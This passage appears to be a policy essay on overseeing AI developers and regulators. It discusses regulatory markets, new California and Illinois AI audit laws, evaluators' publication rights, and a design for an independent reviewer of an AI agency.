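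Hadfield and Clark give two reasons for this arrangement. Officials struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and industry standards bodies, which can, have no right to settle disputes about values on everybody's behalf. Under their plan, elected governments would still choose the goals, and private firms would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer of these private regulators, and an earlier version of the article, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), also listed an OpenAI affiliation for Hadfield. Those interests are a reason to examine the plan carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

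Judging private regulators by their results would work best for frequent, visible harm. A government could count the accidents of self-driving cars under each private regulator and take action against the one with the worst record. It cannot count catastrophes that may never happen, so it would have to measure something else, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Hadfield and Clark report that a Chinese standard already requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A private regulator could help its customers pass a test like that without making their models much safer in other respects.

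Companies that can switch regulators may also look for a lenient one, as Countrywide appears to have done before the financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this. They accept that it would need enough technical skill to judge the private regulators, and enough competing regulators to make the threat of removing one believable. The government would therefore still need expertise, though less of it, because officials would have to understand a handful of regulators instead of every model. Somebody would still have to check whether the officials were doing so.

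### What California and Illinois have enacted

Three state laws signed in 2026 use parts of this idea. California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

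| | Regulatory markets (proposal) | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the verifier? | Government, by licence | Government Operations Agency, by designation | The same agency, by registration | The developer hires any auditor who meets the law's conditions |
| Must developers use one? | Yes | No | Only if another law requires an audit | Yes, if their revenue exceeds $500 million |
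| Who pays? | The company under regulation | The company under assessment may pay | The company under audit may pay | The developer |
| Who can remove the verifier? | Government | The agency | The agency, after notice and a chance to respond | No state power to remove one in Morrison Foerster's account |
| Who checks the licensor? | Voters and legislators | The Legislature receives reports, but no audit of the agency is compulsory | No audit of the agency is compulsory | The state licenses nobody |

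SB 813 changed substantially before it became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by a model if a private body had certified the model. By January 2026 the bill put a new state commission in charge, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, as the bill's source. A similar version, described in the California Assembly analysis, gave seats on the commission to a workers' representative, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The signed law has neither the legal protection nor the commission. It allows a court to consider an audit in a lawsuit, but the audit does not settle the case.

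Dropping the legal protection was an improvement, because it would have given developers a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. But the loss of the commission is a drawback, because its members would have come from several interests and served fixed terms, whereas the Government Operations Agency is part of the governor's administration. The law does require the agency to publish its criteria and report to the Legislature on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers may know which tests are useful, but they will help write the criteria for the people who test their companies' products.

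AB 1405 is closer to a business register than a licence. Auditors must supply their contact details, any qualifications and a description of their methods, but the law does not require the agency to check that the methods work before issuing a number. The law forbids auditors to examine their own work or anyone in whom they have a financial interest, and requires them to describe gaps in the evidence they saw. The audit report goes to the company that ordered it, and there is no general duty to publish it.

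The rule on changing jobs is weaker than in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final text, an auditor may not seek or accept such a job while taking part in the audit, but could apply the day after it ends. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but complaints about licensed accountants go to the accountancy board. In 2025 officials estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025), which suggests they expected some real supervision.

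Illinois's law has more immediate force. It passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who will presumably want to be hired again the next year, and that may depend on a good result. Apart from the rules against conflicts of interest, these are roughly the conditions under which Gujarati auditors reported 7% when the truth was 59%.

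The auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026). Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but AI safety has very few. The technology industry group TechNet complained that the state was asking private companies to make highly subjective safety judgments without national standards, as reported in PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. The complaint has some force, but it could equally be a reason for the state to write standards before 2028.

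According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including passages that the developer removed from its public documents. Morrison Foerster reports that the developer sends only a redacted copy of the audit to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, although it must keep the full version. Officials checking the auditor's work will therefore start with fewer facts than the auditor had. They need the power to inspect full reports and should use it on a random sample every year.

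More of these laws are likely. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". State auditors in California and Illinois can examine the agencies that run the new schemes, as they can most state bodies. But neither California law requires them to, and Morrison Foerster mentions no such requirement in Illinois.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

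In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, the news agency ANI reported. A columnist in the Financial Express responded by accusing both companies of wanting independent scrutiny only if the evaluators did not decide what the public could know. He compared this to a drug company that pays for a trial, picks the investigators and chooses which results to release.

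The columnist acknowledges that both companies say they want the opposite. Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The column identifies no finding that either company suppressed. The disagreement is about what these promises mean when an evaluator and a company want different wording, or when the company says a sentence is dangerous. A contract can give an evaluator full editorial independence and still let the company withhold "confidential information".

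Companies have a good reason to want some control over what evaluators publish. If an evaluator finds a sequence of prompts that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, nobody outside a small group should see it. But in most cases it is safe to publish that such a sequence exists and that the company released the model anyway. The columnist would let companies correct errors, add evidence and point out security risks, while the evaluator kept control of its technical conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to leave out. The public version would still include the conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and a note of any serious disagreement.

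This compromise is sensible, but evaluators who depend on voluntary access will struggle to insist on it. METR could publish a finding against a developer's wishes and then lose early access to that developer's next model. Evaluators need a right of access as well as a written right to publish, and only a law can reliably provide that access.

Ministers can stop a public testing body such as CAISSI from publishing a report by saying that publication would help the country's enemies, and no independent person has the job of checking whether that is true.

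### A design for an agency with secrets

An AI regulator will hold unpublished models, attack methods and perhaps intelligence reports, so an auditor cannot just publish its files. Intelligence agencies have long had this problem. In Britain a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, inspects how they use surveillance powers and reports every year. The Prime Minister may remove damaging passages before publication but must tell Parliament that something has been left out. An AI reviewer could work on similar terms, but with the government having less power over what is removed.

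1. The legislature appoints the reviewer for a single seven-year term, with a budget fixed for several years at a time and a paid two-year ban on joining the agency or a developer afterwards.
2. The reviewer chooses engineers by lot from a list of people with security clearance, leaving out anyone who has recently worked for the agency or for a developer involved in the files under review.
3. The engineers may see every file and test, but only on the agency's own secure computers. They take no copies, and the computers record what they open.
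4. Each year they examine 20 randomly chosen cases in which the agency did nothing, repeat parts of ten evaluations and read every emergency order. They also give the agency two models to test, one of which has a hidden dangerous ability.
5. The reviewer publishes a report within 90 days of finishing. The agency can ask for a cut only by showing that a particular passage would help someone cause serious harm or would expose a secret source. A judge with security clearance and a technical adviser decides within 14 days.
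6. The full version goes to a small legislative committee whose members may see secret material.
7. The agency has 60 days to accept or reject each recommendation in public, with reasons. A year later the reviewer reports what has changed.

Suppose the hidden ability is detailed help with a pathogen, and the agency misses it because its testers stopped after two days. The public report would state that the agency missed a serious biological danger in a trial because it stopped too early, and that the reviewer had withheld one passage describing the danger. Readers could judge the agency's competence without learning anything about the pathogen. The committee would also see the testers' notes and the prompts that reveal the ability.

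The reviewer could not reverse the agency's decisions. An engineer who found a dangerous model already on sale would tell the head of the agency and the committee the same day, but the agency would decide what to do. This would keep responsibility clear, but a stubborn official could ignore a correct warning, though he would later have to explain himself to people who had seen the warning.

The design would be too expensive for a very small agency. Five per cent of CAISSI's budget is $500,000, which would pay three engineers at the $150,000 government salary that Gautam Mukunda cites and leave $50,000 for everything else, including the computing needed to repeat tests. One reviewer could instead serve CAISSI, the export bureau and any new federal regulator. Each extra person with access also makes a leak slightly more likely, and preparing files for the reviewer takes staff time away from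 testing models.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power warned that audited organisations may concentrate on producing records that auditors can check. An AI agency might run many easy, well-documented tests and avoid a difficult investigation with an uncertain result. Random samples and trial models reduce this problem, because good paperwork does not help testers find a hidden ability. Some of the problem remains, so the reviewer should talk to junior staff as well as read what their managers have written.

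### Does every auditor need another?

A sceptic can ask who audits the regulator's auditor. If a captured agency needs an auditor because people with power are unreliable, the auditor seems to need one for the same reason, and so does every auditor after that.

One reply is that auditors have less power than the bodies they examine. An agency can take a product off the market, while the reviewer in this design can only read, test and report. A bad reviewer can still do harm by approving a bad agency, as IAEA reviewers arguably did in Japan. That harm depends on people believing the report, and they have less reason to believe one that lacks evidence they can check.

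Checking an auditor also takes much less work than the original audit. In Gujarat a second set of engineers repeated only a sample of the measurements. Suppose an auditor can gain $100,000 by approving a bad test and has a one in five chance of being caught. A penalty of more than $500,000 in lost work then makes dishonesty unprofitable on average, even though nobody repeats four-fifths of the tests. The same arithmetic applies to Laffont and Tirole's rewards for honest reporting.

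Auditors can also check each other, so oversight does not require an endless series of higher auditors. Audit offices from other countries periodically review GAO's work. A parliamentary commission appoints an outside firm to audit the NAO's accounts, and panels of outsiders have evaluated the IMF's evaluation office several times. These reviewers can be too lenient, particularly when they expect the office they are reviewing to review them later. A panel that includes a known critic is better than one made up entirely of colleagues.

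Each further audit also finds less. Suppose an agency makes 100 wrong decisions, every auditor catches 70% of the mistakes that remain, and every audit costs $2 million:

| Audit | Mistakes found | Mistakes left | Cost per mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 30 | About $29,000 |
| Second | 21 | 9 | About $95,000 |
| Third | About 6 | About 3 | About $317,000 |

A legislature can reasonably stop after one or two audits. A second audit may not be worth the money if the agency's mistakes would only lose a developer some sales, but it is well worth it if a mistake could let an attacker into a hospital's computers.

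The table assumes that each auditor has an independent chance of catching every mistake. If all of them trained in the same few laboratories and share a false belief about how models hide their abilities, the third will miss what the first two missed. The sceptic is right on this point, and adding auditors with the same background will not solve the problem. A legislature would do better to spend the money for extra auditors on publishing the agency's methods, so that someone with different training can find the error.
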